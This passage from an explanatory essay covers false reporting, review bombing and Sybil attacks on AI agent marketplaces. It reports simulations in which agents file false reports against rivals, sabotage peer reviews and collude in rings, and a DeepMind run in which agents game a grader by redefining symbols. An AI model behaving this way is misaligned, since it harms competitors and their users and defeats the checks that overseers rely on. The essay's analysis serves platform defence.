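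The chatbots' behavior is also hard to explain as strategy. A chatbot earned a point by beating a randomly chosen opponent, so removing an opponent of average strength would not have improved the reporter's chance of winning its next match, although it might have moved the reporter up the leaderboard. The bad chatbots filed false reports anyway, perhaps to raise their rank or perhaps on the assumption that fewer competitors must be better. The instructions may have encouraged this. In early trials the chatbots rarely reported anyone, so the researchers told all of them to consider how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent deserved a report. Good chatbots got the same instruction, so it can't by itself explain why bad ones lied more, but it could have raised the number of reports.

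In the marketing and chatbot settings, agents with hostile prompts that told them only to win filed somewhat more false reports than good agents did. Agents with hostile prompts approached the level of the fine-tuned agents only when the prompt suggested abusing enforcement. In the fishery, however, even the mildest hostile prompt produced far more false reports than fine-tuning did. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that prompted agents attacked indiscriminately while fine-tuned ones adapted to the setting. This is plausible, since the prompt described the environment as a zero-sum contest, which the fishery was not. But the prompted agents ran on a version of the model built for extended reasoning and the fine-tuned ones did not, so the choice of model may account for part of the difference.

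### More training, more competitors and another model

In the marketing setting, agents fine-tuned on 1,000 examples filed no reports, perhaps because they had not learned to use the reporting tool properly. When the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 20,000, good agents filed more accurate reports and bad agents filed more false ones. This suggests that further training on bad data makes the abuse worse, although only two of the three amounts tested produced any reports.

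The number of competitors made no clear difference to the rate of false reporting in any setting. By the formula for equal shares, removing one of 16 marketing agents is worth about 17 times as much as removing one of 64, but the bad agents' rate stayed roughly flat. Showing marketing agents more of their rivals' posts made no difference either. Since agents gave up nothing by filing a report, even the small gain in the larger market made one worthwhile, so an agent that calculated the gain and one that never considered its size could have behaved the same way. Ye and Steinhardt leave both possibilities open.

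They also found the same pattern in a second model family when they repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the underlying model. After the same fine-tuning, bad agents again filed more false reports than accurate ones in the marketing and chatbot settings, and mostly accurate ones in the fishery.

These results are best read as evidence that a model with unrelated bad training can turn a reporting tool against its competitors without anyone telling it to. They are not a forecast of how often agents on real platforms will lie about each other, because half of the agents were bad by design, no new agents could join after the start, removed agents could not appeal, and owners could not see what their agents were doing and switch them off. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that the settings are abstractions and that sorting agents into good and bad is crude.

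### Sabotage by ordinary models

Models that weren't trained to misbehave also mark down competitors when they have the option. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an academic conference in which 50 language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's. The conference accepted about a quarter of the papers in each round. When reviewing a rival's paper, an agent could give its honest score or lower it by two levels. A dishonest score had a 1% chance of being caught in an audit, in which case the reviewer couldn't submit papers for two rounds.

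When every agent could submit up to three papers a round, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 12% of its opportunities to sabotage others with a dishonestly low score, and Qwen3.7-Flash took 14%. Neither model had been fine-tuned to misbehave or told to win at all costs. But their instructions described the dishonest score as an available move and set out the payoffs, so the agents did not have to come up with the idea. They were also told the honest score, so the low scores were not honest mistakes. A low score is less drastic than a report, but it could serve the same purpose on a platform that ranks agents by rating.

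Li and colleagues then made sabotage more valuable by tying each agent's submission limit to its past scores, so that a low score could hold a competitor back for several rounds. In a larger version of the conference, simple programs that calculated their expected payoffs raised their sabotage rate from 10% to 61%. The language models changed little. DeepSeek's rate rose to 20%, and Qwen's fell to 10%. So the inequality is a better guide to where a platform is vulnerable than to how often a particular model will attack.

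Alliances had a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues placed some agents in rings of five and told them to maximise the ring's acceptances, DeepSeek members sabotaged outsiders at 75% to 80% of opportunities and Qwen members at 30% to 32%. The increase is partly rational, because a ring has more chances to benefit from each act of sabotage. Pushing a rival below the cutoff frees one place, but the saboteur can't choose which rejected paper gets it. If 100 rejected papers are equally likely to move up and the saboteur wrote one of them, its expected gain is 0.01 acceptances. If its four allies each wrote one of the others, the ring's expected gain is 0.05, at the same risk of an audit.

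The researchers then removed this reason by telling ring members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still sabotaged 39% of the time, compared with 12% for agents outside the rings. For Qwen, the rates were 26% and 15%. Just being told they belonged to an alliance seems to have made the models more hostile to everyone else. A company that describes its agents to one another as a team might unintentionally cause some of the same hostility.

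Restricting who may judge can also give an advantage to those who already qualify. In another simulation without language models, Li and colleagues allowed only agents that had qualified through accepted papers to review. When everyone was honest, agents that started out qualified had almost the same number of acceptances per round as those that did not, 0.285 compared with 0.282. With sabotage, the figures were 0.316 and 0.287. An agent marketplace that accepted reports only from established agents might keep out some throwaway accounts, but those established agents could then report newcomers that couldn't report them back.

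### Hotels and restaurants

Human businesses have had longer to learn this kind of attack. Mayzlin and colleagues looked for it by comparing TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, with Expedia, which accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night through the site in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room and leaving a record of the card payment. People on the odd-jobs site Fiverr offered to write positive or negative hotel reviews for TripAdvisor for $5.

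In October 2011 the researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large American cities. For each hotel, they subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. This gap was wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general, but that by itself would affect hotels with and without neighbours alike. Hotels in busy areas might really be worse, but that by itself would lower their ratings on both sites.

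The gap was 1.9 percentage points wider for hotels with a neighbour, but the increase varied widely with who owned the neighbour. It was 4.7 points when the neighbour was an independent hotel with a small owner, 3.0 points when it was a chain hotel with a small owner, and about half a point when it was a chain hotel whose owner had many properties.

The P term in the inequality helps explain this pattern. A fake review helps one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel with the same owner. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an Irish case in which a hotel executive had asked for fake positive reviews. TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and also removed reviews from other hotels in the group, even though the hotels did not share a brand. This suggests that a company running 40 agents under one verified name has more to lose from filing a false report than the owner of a single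 agent, provided the platform can tell that the same company runs all 40.

The damage to each hotel was modest. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, about 30 of them with one or two stars, and being next to a small owner's independent hotel added about six fake negative reviews. Adding six one-star reviews to 120 that average 3.52 stars lowers the average by about 0.12. A similarly small drop might push an agent below a cutoff if its score was just above it.

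Mayzlin and colleagues never identify an individual fake review, so their conclusion depends on ruling out other causes of the pattern. The main alternative, that users of the two sites have different tastes, seems unlikely. TripAdvisor's users would have to particularly dislike hotels whose neighbours have small owners, when guests usually can't tell who owns the building next door. The extra effect of an independent neighbour is less certain than the other results because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

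*Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about restaurants by a different method. Yelp's software had filtered out roughly 16% of about 316,000 reviews of Boston-area restaurants as suspicious, and the study used these as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable filtered reviews. Chain restaurants, which depend less on Yelp for their reputation, were less likely to have favourable filtered reviews.

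The weak point is the filter, which surely catches some honest reviewers and misses some skilled liars. Luca and Zervas support their results with data on businesses that a Yelp sting caught trying to buy reviews, but those businesses mostly wanted praise for themselves, so the sting is better evidence about self-promotion than about attacks on rivals. The hotel study compares two sites while the Yelp study relies on a filter, so it is encouraging that both find more hostile reviews where competition is closer.

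### Takedown notices

Copyright takedown notices are a closer parallel to reports against agents, because a successful notice removes a page from search results instead of lowering a score. American law gives search engines a strong reason to act on notices quickly, which keeps q high.

*Efficient Process or "Chilling Effects"?* (Urban and Quilter, 2006) found that 57% of the copyright takedown notices asking Google to remove links from its search index came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. About 30% of all the notices in the study's sample raised an obvious question for a court, such as a clear fair-use defence. Neither figure measures how often competitors file false reports. Competitors do copy each other's photographs and product descriptions, and a business whose work was copied is entitled to complain. But the 57% does show that a reporting channel meant for all copyright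 owners can end up being used largely by businesses against their rivals.

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam, accusing them of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent takedown notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, or about 1,800 per account. According to Google, the men appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts and wanted to remove competing sellers from its search results. A single notice can list many addresses, so attacking each one took little effort, and defendants living abroad had little reason to fear an American penalty. Even a successful lawsuit would come long after the sellers had lost sales.

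## Coordinated mass reporting and review bombing

A competitor who files a false report alone does all the work and shares the benefit with every surviving rival. An organised campaign takes only a minute or two of each participant's time, and many participants don't expect to gain anything. They may be angry at the target, loyal to whoever asked them to join in, or convinced that the target deserves it. This makes it hard to predict who will face a campaign from a competitor's likely profit.

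Flag bombing means sending many coordinated reports against one target in a short time, to trigger an automatic rule or overwhelm the reviewers. Review bombing is a burst of negative ratings meant to lower a target's score, often for reasons unrelated to its quality. One party with many accounts can do either, but campaigns with many real participants are harder to judge because each participant is entitled to complain.

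### How a campaign works

Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, draw on research by Brittany Fiore-Silfvast to describe a campaign called "Operation Smackdown". Bloggers angered by pro-Muslim videos on YouTube launched it in 2007 and were still running it in 2011. They collected target videos in playlists, published step-by-step instructions for flagging, and announced a target for the day on Twitter. They told supporters to choose the complaint category "promotes terrorism". The bloggers celebrated each removal and attacked YouTube for the videos it left up.

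When an organiser announces a target on a particular day, reports that would otherwise be scattered across the site are made against the same target at about the same time. Telling everyone which category to report under makes their separate complaints look like agreement. The category can also affect how quickly the platform responds. YouTube looked immediately at videos flagged for sexual content involving minors, and might put graphic nudity ahead of drug abuse. An organiser can therefore get a faster response by choosing a serious accusation, even if it fits the target badly.

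On a marketplace that hides a listing after a few reports, as ClawHub did, a campaign needs only a handful of supporters. Larger numbers matter more where people make the decision, because many reports can make a complaint look like public opinion or overwhelm the reviewers.

AI agents have already carried out parts of a coordinated attack in simulations by Ye and Steinhardt and by Li and colleagues. The agents tried to recruit other reporters and worked as a ring to give outsiders low ratings.

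### What a flag leaves out

Crawford and Gillespie argue that a flag expresses very little. On the video service Vine, a user could report a post with one click but could not say which rule it broke or how badly, or withdraw the report. Other sites offered longer menus but still gave users no way to say that something was troubling and should nevertheless stay up. A flag might be a prank between friends, an attack by a professional competitor, revenge for a quarrel elsewhere or part of a harassment campaign, and they write that "it is often impossible to tell the difference".

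A lack of flags is just as ambiguous. Viewers who don't flag a video may approve of it, not care, not know about the button, or doubt that using it would help. Some are offended but think the video should stay. A platform that receives 5,000 flags on a video with a million views can't conclude that the other 995,000 viewers were content. The problem is probably worse with agents, since a customer may never notice that an agent has copied private data.

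This vagueness can suit the platform, which can cite flags as the community's judgement when it wants to remove something and dismiss them as manipulation when it doesn't. YouTube kept a heavily flagged video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests in 2009, because it considered the video newsworthy. YouTube removed a British health service's film about teenage pregnancy after users flagged it, then restored the film after learning who had made it.

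Crawford and Gillespie's point still applies to newer systems, although the menus they surveyed are more than a decade old. ClawHub required reporters to give a reason, but its published threshold was a number of reports, with no mention of how good the reasons had to be.

Removing the report button would hurt people who need it. In 2013 Caroline Criado-Perez, who had campaigned for more women on British banknotes, received many rape threats on Twitter. More than 120,000 people signed a petition asking Twitter to review its policies, and the company added a way to report individual tweets. A few weeks later, white supremacists were using it to shut down feminists' accounts. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media posts, describes flags as a powerful tool that platforms often design without enough thought for the users who rely on it.

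### When reviewers fall behind

A mass-reporting campaign can keep an agent out of the market even if reviewers reject every report. Suppose a platform hides an agent when the reports arrive and restores it once reviewers have rejected them all. If the campaign sends 5,000 reports and reviewers clear 500 a day, the review takes 5,000/500 = 10 days, and the agent can stay hidden for up to that long. A platform that counted only upheld reports would not record this as a mistake.

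An attack can keep delaying other reports after the target has returned. If B reports are waiting, reviewers clear c a day, and a new reports arrive each day, the backlog takes B/(c − a) days to disappear. With 5,000 reports waiting, 500 reviews a day, and 400 ordinary reports arriving each day, that is 50 days. If reviewers take reports in order, the target returns after ten days, but an honest report filed just after the attack also waits ten days, and one filed on day 25 waits five. If ordinary reports already take up all 500 daily reviews, the backlog never clears.

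If reviewers group reports by target and make one decision for each, 5,000 reports against one agent become a single case that they could close on the first day. The organisers would then have to spread their reports across many targets. Under ClawHub's published limits, 250 people with 20 active reports each could hide 1,250 listings by sending four reports against each listing. Reviewers would need two and a half days to clear those cases.

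Reports against the same agent may describe different offences, so a reviewer who sees a hundred absurd accusations and dismisses the whole batch may miss a real one. The owner of a rule-breaking agent might even welcome a clumsy campaign against it, because the false reports could hide the true ones.

### Mass reporting on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, Facebook's owner, caught a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government to get Facebook to remove them (Gleicher, 2021, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report*). Its members filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against a target. According to Hack Liberty, which quotes Meta's fuller account, impersonation was among the most common accusations. Facebook had already removed another Vietnamese group, E47, in July 2021. E47 mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according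 to VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*.

The network mainly used real accounts and duplicates of them, so removing obviously fake accounts would not have stopped it. Meta's rule against mass reporting covers people who work together to get an account or post "incorrectly taken down". Coordination alone doesn't break this rule, so Meta has to work out whether the accusations are false before calling the reporting abusive. Gleicher doesn't say how many activists lost their accounts, so the case is better evidence of how large a campaign can be than of how often one succeeds.

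People without supporters can pay for a similar result. PetaPixel's *Scammers Accept Cash to Get Anyone Banned from Instagram* (2021) describes services that charged as little as $5 to get an account banned. Their operators were also linked to at least one service that restored banned accounts, and restoring an account could cost thousands of dollars. One target wrote a script to show how easy mass reporting was. He or she told Motherboard, the technology site that investigated the trade, that such bans let attackers "censor at will".

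ProPublica investigated OBN, a prominent seller of account bans whose customers included jilted lovers, jealous friends and business rivals. OBN claimed to have made about $300,000 from banning and unbanning accounts. A former adult performer's lawsuit against Meta includes messages in which OBN says someone paid $3,000 to have her account banned. She paid OBN the same amount to restore it, without success. A model with nearly 8 million followers said losing her account cost her $300,000 in income.

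These figures come from a seller's boasts and from aggrieved victims, one of whom was suing. Meta told ProPublica that OBN had some short-term success but more often lied about being able to ban and restore accounts. Meta has reasons to play down the problem, but it still conceded that false reports removed some accounts. OBN also used hacking and impersonation, so the cases don't show what a large number of reports could achieve alone.

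Restoration fees give attackers a reason to target accounts that no competitor wants removed. OBN often asked for as much as $5,000 to restore an account. If one target in a hundred paid that, each attempt would bring in $50 on average, ten times the price of the cheapest ban. An agent that earns its owner money every day would be an obvious target for the same scheme, especially if the platform is slow to answer appeals.

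Reports may reduce an account's visibility without getting it banned. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* describes a user whose posts disappeared from Instagram's "explore" tab after someone reported her. A marketing professional also told AlgorithmWatch that a Facebook representative had confirmed that frequent reports could make an account less visible. An anecdote and a second-hand confirmation are weak evidence, but users would struggle to gather better evidence because platforms seldom tell them when they have been down-ranked.

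### What happens to a bombed score

Sony released the video game The Last of Us Part II on 19 June 2020. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (2021) recounts that within days the game had more user reviews than anything else on Metacritic, a site that collects ratings from critics and the public. Critics had rated it 9.3 out of 10, but its user score was 5.7, below the site's average of about 7. Some people disliked what the story did with the previous game's main character, and others objected to what they saw as its politics. Protesters could submit a zero without ever opening the game, and it would count as much toward the average as a zero from someone who had finished it.

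Metacritic has since made users wait at least 48 hours before reviewing a new game, and it removes many reviews it considers part of a bombing. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) points out that these removals make bombings harder to study, because the reviews researchers most want to see may be gone. Ratings without text are harder still to investigate, because Metacritic doesn't show who submitted them.

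Valve, which runs the game store Steam, tries to correct the score without deleting reviews. Only people with recorded playtime can review a game, according to Valve's *User Reviews*. Since March 2019, Valve has also excluded some bursts of reviews from the score. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* quotes the company's description of the process. An automatic tool detects unusual review activity on every game, but not its cause, and alerts a team of people to investigate. If the team decides that the reviews are unrelated to whether future buyers will enjoy the game, Valve marks the period and leaves every review from it out of the score.

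Steam displays one score for a game's last 30 days of reviews and another for its whole life, and a review bombing can lower the recent score far more. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, including 200 from the past month, and 95% of each group are positive. A thousand new negative reviews would lower the lifetime score to about 86% and the recent score to about 16%. Seeing both scores gives buyers a clue that something sudden has happened, but they can't tell from the scores whether the game has become worse or has merely made people angry.

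By excluding all reviews from a given period from a game's score, Valve avoids having to judge each reviewer's honesty. However, Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* notes that this also excludes legitimate reviews. If an agent received a harmful update during a review-bombing campaign, the same method would exclude its customers' warnings about the update.

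People can also disagree about what counts as off-topic. According to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*, Valve treats complaints about anti-copying software and changes to licence terms as off-topic, even though they can be accurate and come from real customers. Valve argues that most players don't care about these issues, and that those who do will look beyond the score. This is reasonable enough for games. But a change in licence terms for an agent might let the agent's owner keep customers' private files, and a platform would be wrong to treat complaints about that as irrelevant to the agent's quality.

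Valve's staff don't exclude every burst of reviews. After the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, Ubisoft gave away Assassin's Creed Unity, which includes a model of the cathedral, and players posted a wave of positive reviews. Valve left them in the score. More recently, Notebookcheck described a developer who faced negative reviews accusing him of celebrating a political influencer's death. Valve's support staff left those reviews online, although they had nothing to do with the game.

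A platform might try to avoid such judgements by ignoring reviewers with little experience of the product, but data from *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a study of Steam reviews, suggest that this would remove a disproportionate number of complaints. Between January 2017 and September 2019, 81.0% of about 7.6 million reviews were positive, compared with 65.3% of the 591,000 written by people who had played for less than two hours. Excluding those 591,000 would have removed about 14% of all negative reviews and 6% of positive ones. Some of the excluded reviews may have come from campaigns, but people also tend to stop playing a game they dislike. Similarly, customers whom an agent cheats on the first job are unlikely to hire it again, so a filter based on experience would tend to exclude their reviews.

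Asking more customers for ratings may be a gentler defence. In a study of how prompting for reviews affects ratings, 91.4% of reviews in the later data, from December 2019 to January 2021, were positive, a higher share than in the earlier data. The two sets of data also covered different games and dates, so the prompt may not explain the whole increase. But if prompting brings in satisfied customers who would otherwise not have left a rating, it also makes review bombing harder, because their ratings dilute the hostile ones.

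### Telling a campaign from a justified crowd

If a new version of an agent deletes customers' files, many customers will complain on the same day. They will be angry, they may have read each other's posts, and they will probably use similar words. Some may urge others to report the agent. A platform that treats these patterns as evidence of manipulation will protect the agents that harm the most people at once.

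How suspicious a platform should be of a burst of reports depends partly on how common coordinated false-reporting campaigns are. Suppose a marketplace has 950 compliant agents and 50 that break a rule. In one year, one in five rule-breaking agents draws a burst of justified complaints, and one in a hundred compliant agents is hit by a false-reporting campaign. The platform would see 10 justified bursts and 9 or 10 false ones. A burst would be almost as likely to be false as true, even though a compliant agent has only a 1% chance of being targeted.

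Now suppose the platform adopts a filter that dismisses 90% of review bombings but also half of justified mass complaints. About one bombing and five justified mass complaints would get through. The filter would protect eight or nine compliant agents, but the platform would also ignore correct complaints about five agents that broke the rules. That might be acceptable if the offence was sending too many messages, but not if it was stealing passwords.

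One possible improvement is to look for agreement among people who don't usually agree. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, displays a proposed note when users who have tended to disagree in the past rate it helpful. A marketplace could similarly give more weight to a complaint shared by unconnected groups of customers than to one from a single group. However, organised groups may learn to imitate disagreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study by researchers from Stanford and X, tested coordinated manipulation of Community Notes in simulations. X introduced countermeasures before the study was published, which suggests that the researchers found weaknesses worth fixing.

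### The DeepMind swarm

In the Google DeepMind experiment, some agents cheated at mathematics and others objected. The complaints were true but resembled a coordinated campaign in several ways, which makes the experiment a useful test of these signals. All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system automatically added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating, but the only enforcement was an automatic grader. The first accepted answer to a problem closed it to all other agents.

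The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reports that the run began at 11:18 UTC and that the agents had legitimately solved 37 of the 71 problems by 12:15. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could make a hard theorem trivial by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The grader accepted the result. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs in the library and copied the method, and within about 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

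Clark (2026) reports the paper's breakdown in *Import AI 472*. Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw without much hesitation, and another 5% joined them after holding back. The researchers classed 24% as whistleblowers, while 62% never noticed the flaw. There were 100 agents, so 14 cheated and 24 objected. The whistleblower category also covers agents that warned others, joined a boycott or proposed repairs, so not all 24 filed formal complaints.

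In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) reports that Prover-beta discovered the trick after losing a difficult problem. It warned three others privately, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and stopped work until the organisers restored fair conditions. Prover-rho wrote a test file and confirmed that the trick worked but didn't use it. It then reported the trick, posted a public warning that called the conference "a sham", and left. Prover-phi wanted the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

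Nobody was reading the complaints during the run, so they didn't stop anything. If the organisers had been monitoring them with a system for detecting flag bombing, the protest's rapid growth would have looked suspicious. A closer look at the logs would have shown a likely cause, since the agents had just started finishing the hardest remaining problems much faster than the easier ones. That would have been a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't have ruled out flag bombing, because review bombs also tend to follow something the target did.

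The wording of the complaints would also have been hard to interpret. Many described the same trick, and several were melodramatic. Prover-beta told the others that they had "been swindled". Since all the agents used the same model, even independent complaints might have sounded alike, but a dishonest organiser could ask a language model to phrase every report differently. These complaints stood out because they contained different pieces of work. One agent had built a test, while others proposed ways to make the grader check what a submission had actually proved.

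Checking the agents' shared history would have been even more misleading. They came from the same operator, started at the same time and messaged one another about the fraud, so a system that looked for linked accounts might well have treated them as one party. They also had a motive, since they were losing a race and reopening the problems would have given them another chance to win. The organisers could not have relied on reporters having clean records either. Clark notes that agents that had used the exploit, including prover-zeta and prover-iota, also submitted reports on how to repair it.

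Counting the complainants would have worked badly too. If a majority of all agents had needed to report a cheat, the whistleblowers' reports would have had no effect, because most of the swarm didn't know anything was wrong. If four reports had been enough, the whistleblowers could have removed the cheats, but the 14 cheats could also have removed the whistleblowers. Since the agents had no power to penalise one another, the experiment doesn't show whether the cheats would have tried.

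The strongest signal didn't depend on who complained or how many joined in. An organiser could have run prover-rho's test file and seen the grader accept a fraudulent proof, so one complaint would have been enough. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026) reports that the DeepMind researchers recommend monitored channels and penalties that increase gradually. Their case is unusually easy, though, because the disputed work was public and a computer could check it. A platform that receives 24 complaints about a misleading advertisement, or about private messages that only the complainants have seen, can't verify them by running a file.

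## Fake identities behind reports

When a platform can't check a complaint directly, it often relies on how many separate parties have made it, but one person with enough accounts can file all the complaints. Under ClawHub's published rule, four accounts were enough to hide a skill. Fake accounts, known as Sybil identities, also hide that the reports come from the same source, so a single competitor's complaint looks like complaints from four strangers. If a verifier rejects a report, the attacker can abandon the account that filed it.

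Being able to discard accounts weakens any penalty for false reports. In the earlier example, a $50 penalty deterred the competitor with $200 to gain and a $1 filing cost unless the chance of success was above about 20%. But if the platform can only collect the penalty from an account that costs $1 to replace, the competitor will replace the account instead of paying. The penalty is then effectively $1, and filing is profitable whenever the chance of success is above 2/201, or about 1%.

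### Why a platform can't simply exclude them

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered a network of computers that know one another only through messages, with no trusted authority to verify identities. A computer in this network can test a newcomer itself or accept newcomers that its existing contacts vouch for. Douceur proved that both methods let fake identities through.

A direct test of whether two identities are separate has to demand something that one machine could not do while posing as both. For example, each identity might have to solve a different computational puzzle within a minute. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 identities. The platform must also test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass the test under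 one name after another. A registry that accepts new agents every day can't test them all at once.

Vouching has its own weaknesses. Suppose a platform accepts anyone whom four existing members vouch for. An attacker who gets four identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If members test applicants' computing power before vouching but run the tests at different times, an attacker with only enough power for one identity can reuse it for each test. With 100 honest members, the attacker can approach them in groups of four, using a new name for each group, and get 25 identities accepted.

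Fake identities would undermine many aggregation rules, including the median. In a marketplace with 26 participants, one who holds 25 identities can submit as many ratings as the other 25 combined.

According to Douceur, a system without an authority could avoid these problems only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested all identities at the same time, and each identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for large networks. They seem even less realistic for AI agents, since a hobbyist's agent may run on a laptop and a competitor's in a data centre.

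The proof concerns keeping fake identities out, so it leaves open the possibility of letting them in and limiting what they can do.

### Copying a good reputation

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that fake identities can gain an advantage under any symmetric scoring formula, except useless ones such as giving everyone the same score. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming the participants leaves the scores unchanged.

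Suppose that among three agents, P and Q have both praised R, R has praised Q, and nobody has praised P. Most reputation formulas would rank R highest and P lowest. P then creates three identities, P′, Q′ and R′, and has them copy the original pattern of praise.

| Original ratings | Ratings among P's new identities |
|---|---|
| P praises R | P′ praises R′ |
| Q praises R | Q′ praises R′ |
| R praises Q | R′ praises Q′ |

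No rating connects the two halves. If P swapped names with P′, Q with Q′ and R with R′, the list of ratings would be the same. A symmetric formula must therefore give R′ the same score as R. P started at the bottom and now controls an identity that scores as high as the best agent in the market. This is true for any symmetric formula, however complicated. The formula could mark down both halves, but R would then lose as much as R′.

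This matters for false reports if the platform gives more weight to reporters with higher scores. P's own complaint against Q might carry little weight, but the same complaint from R′ would carry as much as one from R.

A formula can fall outside the proof by treating some participants differently from others. For example, Q could calculate scores from its own point of view, trusting only agents it can reach through a chain of praise. Q has praised R, but no chain leads from Q to R′, so R′ gets nothing. Cheng and Friedman describe conditions under which formulas based on such chains are Sybil-proof. But each agent may then see different scores. A registry that wants to publish a single score has to choose whose point of view to use, and whoever chooses becomes the kind of authority that open registries try to avoid.

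Personal scores can also fail when a platform adds them up. Maximum flow, a common method, scores an agent by how much trust could flow to it from the observer, like water through pipes. Suppose Q trusts P up to 5 units, and P has ten fake identities that it claims to trust completely. Each can score at most 5, because all the trust has to pass through Q's link to P. But the formula calculates each score separately, so all ten can score 5. If they all report the same rival and the platform adds their scores, the complaint has a weight of 50. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out this weakness. Maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's standard, which considers the score of each fake identity, but the total across all of them can grow without limit.

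### The cost of being new

In whitewashing, an agent uses identities one after another, dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a clean one. In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued that when names are easy to replace, a community has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2011), which they wrote with Rahul Sami, is an overview of how to design reputation systems for users who act strategically.

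A simplified version of the 2001 argument needs three quantities. Let g be the gain from cheating once, e the price of a new identity, and L the income that a newcomer loses because others don't trust it yet. Cheating and starting again pays when

g > e + L

so the community can deter it only if L is at least g − e. If new identities are free and newcomers are treated like everyone else, both e and L are zero, and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. If an agent can gain $200 by cheating and a new name costs $1, newcomers have to lose at least $199. Honest newcomers lose the same amount, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have returned.

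A reporting system that distrusts newcomers gives less weight to reports from new accounts. This makes throwaway accounts less useful, but it also discounts the report of a customer who was robbed on its first purchase. A platform that weights reporters by their past accuracy faces the same choice about accounts with no track record.

An attacker can get around a minimum account age by registering accounts early and waiting. Registries already contain many idle identities. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based agent markets had registered more than 550,000 identities by October 2026. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, only 3% to 15% of registered agents had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. Most of the others may be harmless placeholders, but a placeholder registered in January would rank as more trustworthy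 under an age requirement than a working agent registered last week.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for names, or giving each person one permanent name. An entry fee raises e, so participants don't need to distrust newcomers as much, but it keeps out honest people who can't afford it.

### Tracing raters to a common funder

If a platform can't stop people from creating fake identities, it can look for signs that one party controls several of them. Xiong and colleagues did this by flagging ERC-8004 raters whose wallets received their first money from the same funder. If that funder had received its own first money from another wallet in the network, they followed the link back to the original source. They also treated an address that appeared on several chains as one party, so a wallet that funded one rater on BSC and another on Base connected the two.

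| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents with no ratings left after removal | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |
| Agents with flagged and unflagged ratings | 164 | 154 | 2,677 |
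| Median effect of flagged ratings on those agents' scores | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

One funder financed 20 of the 76 wallets that rated agents on BSC. Those 20 wallets wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on the chain. A customer who saw dozens of ratings on a BSC agent might reasonably have assumed that dozens of parties had used it.

The clearest sign of throwaway identities came from Base. One operator funded 80 wallets through the same smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never used again. They look much more like one program running 80 times than like 80 customers. The flagged shares in the table come from a rule that ignores smart contracts as funders, because contracts often serve many unrelated people. The rule would miss this group unless something else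 connected its wallets. The researchers found the group only by checking who had operated the contract.

### Why scores moved in both directions

The last row of the table shows how much the flagged ratings changed the scores of agents that also had other ratings. On Ethereum, they raised the typical score by 11 points, as one would expect if owners were using extra wallets to praise their own agents. On BSC, they lowered it by 9.1 points. That could be a sign of competitors attacking each other, but there are more innocent explanations.

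Most BSC ratings were between 70 and 80, and the group of 20 wallets gave a score of 70 in 73% of its ratings. Suppose an agent has one rating of 90 from a customer and one flagged rating of 70 from this group. The flagged rating lowers the agent's average from 90 to 80, even if the wallet that submitted it gives 70 to nearly everyone. Giving nearly everyone the same score would fit the automated rating that Xiong and colleagues suspected.

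The registry's mixed scales could also be responsible. Many Ethereum raters entered a 1 under a "reachable" tag to mean that the agent had responded, which lowers an average of scores out of 100. This might help explain why flagged ratings lowered the median score by 33.5 points among 13 Ethereum agents that had a valid registration but no declared service. Some of those agents may also have been attacked. With so few cases, it is hard to tell.

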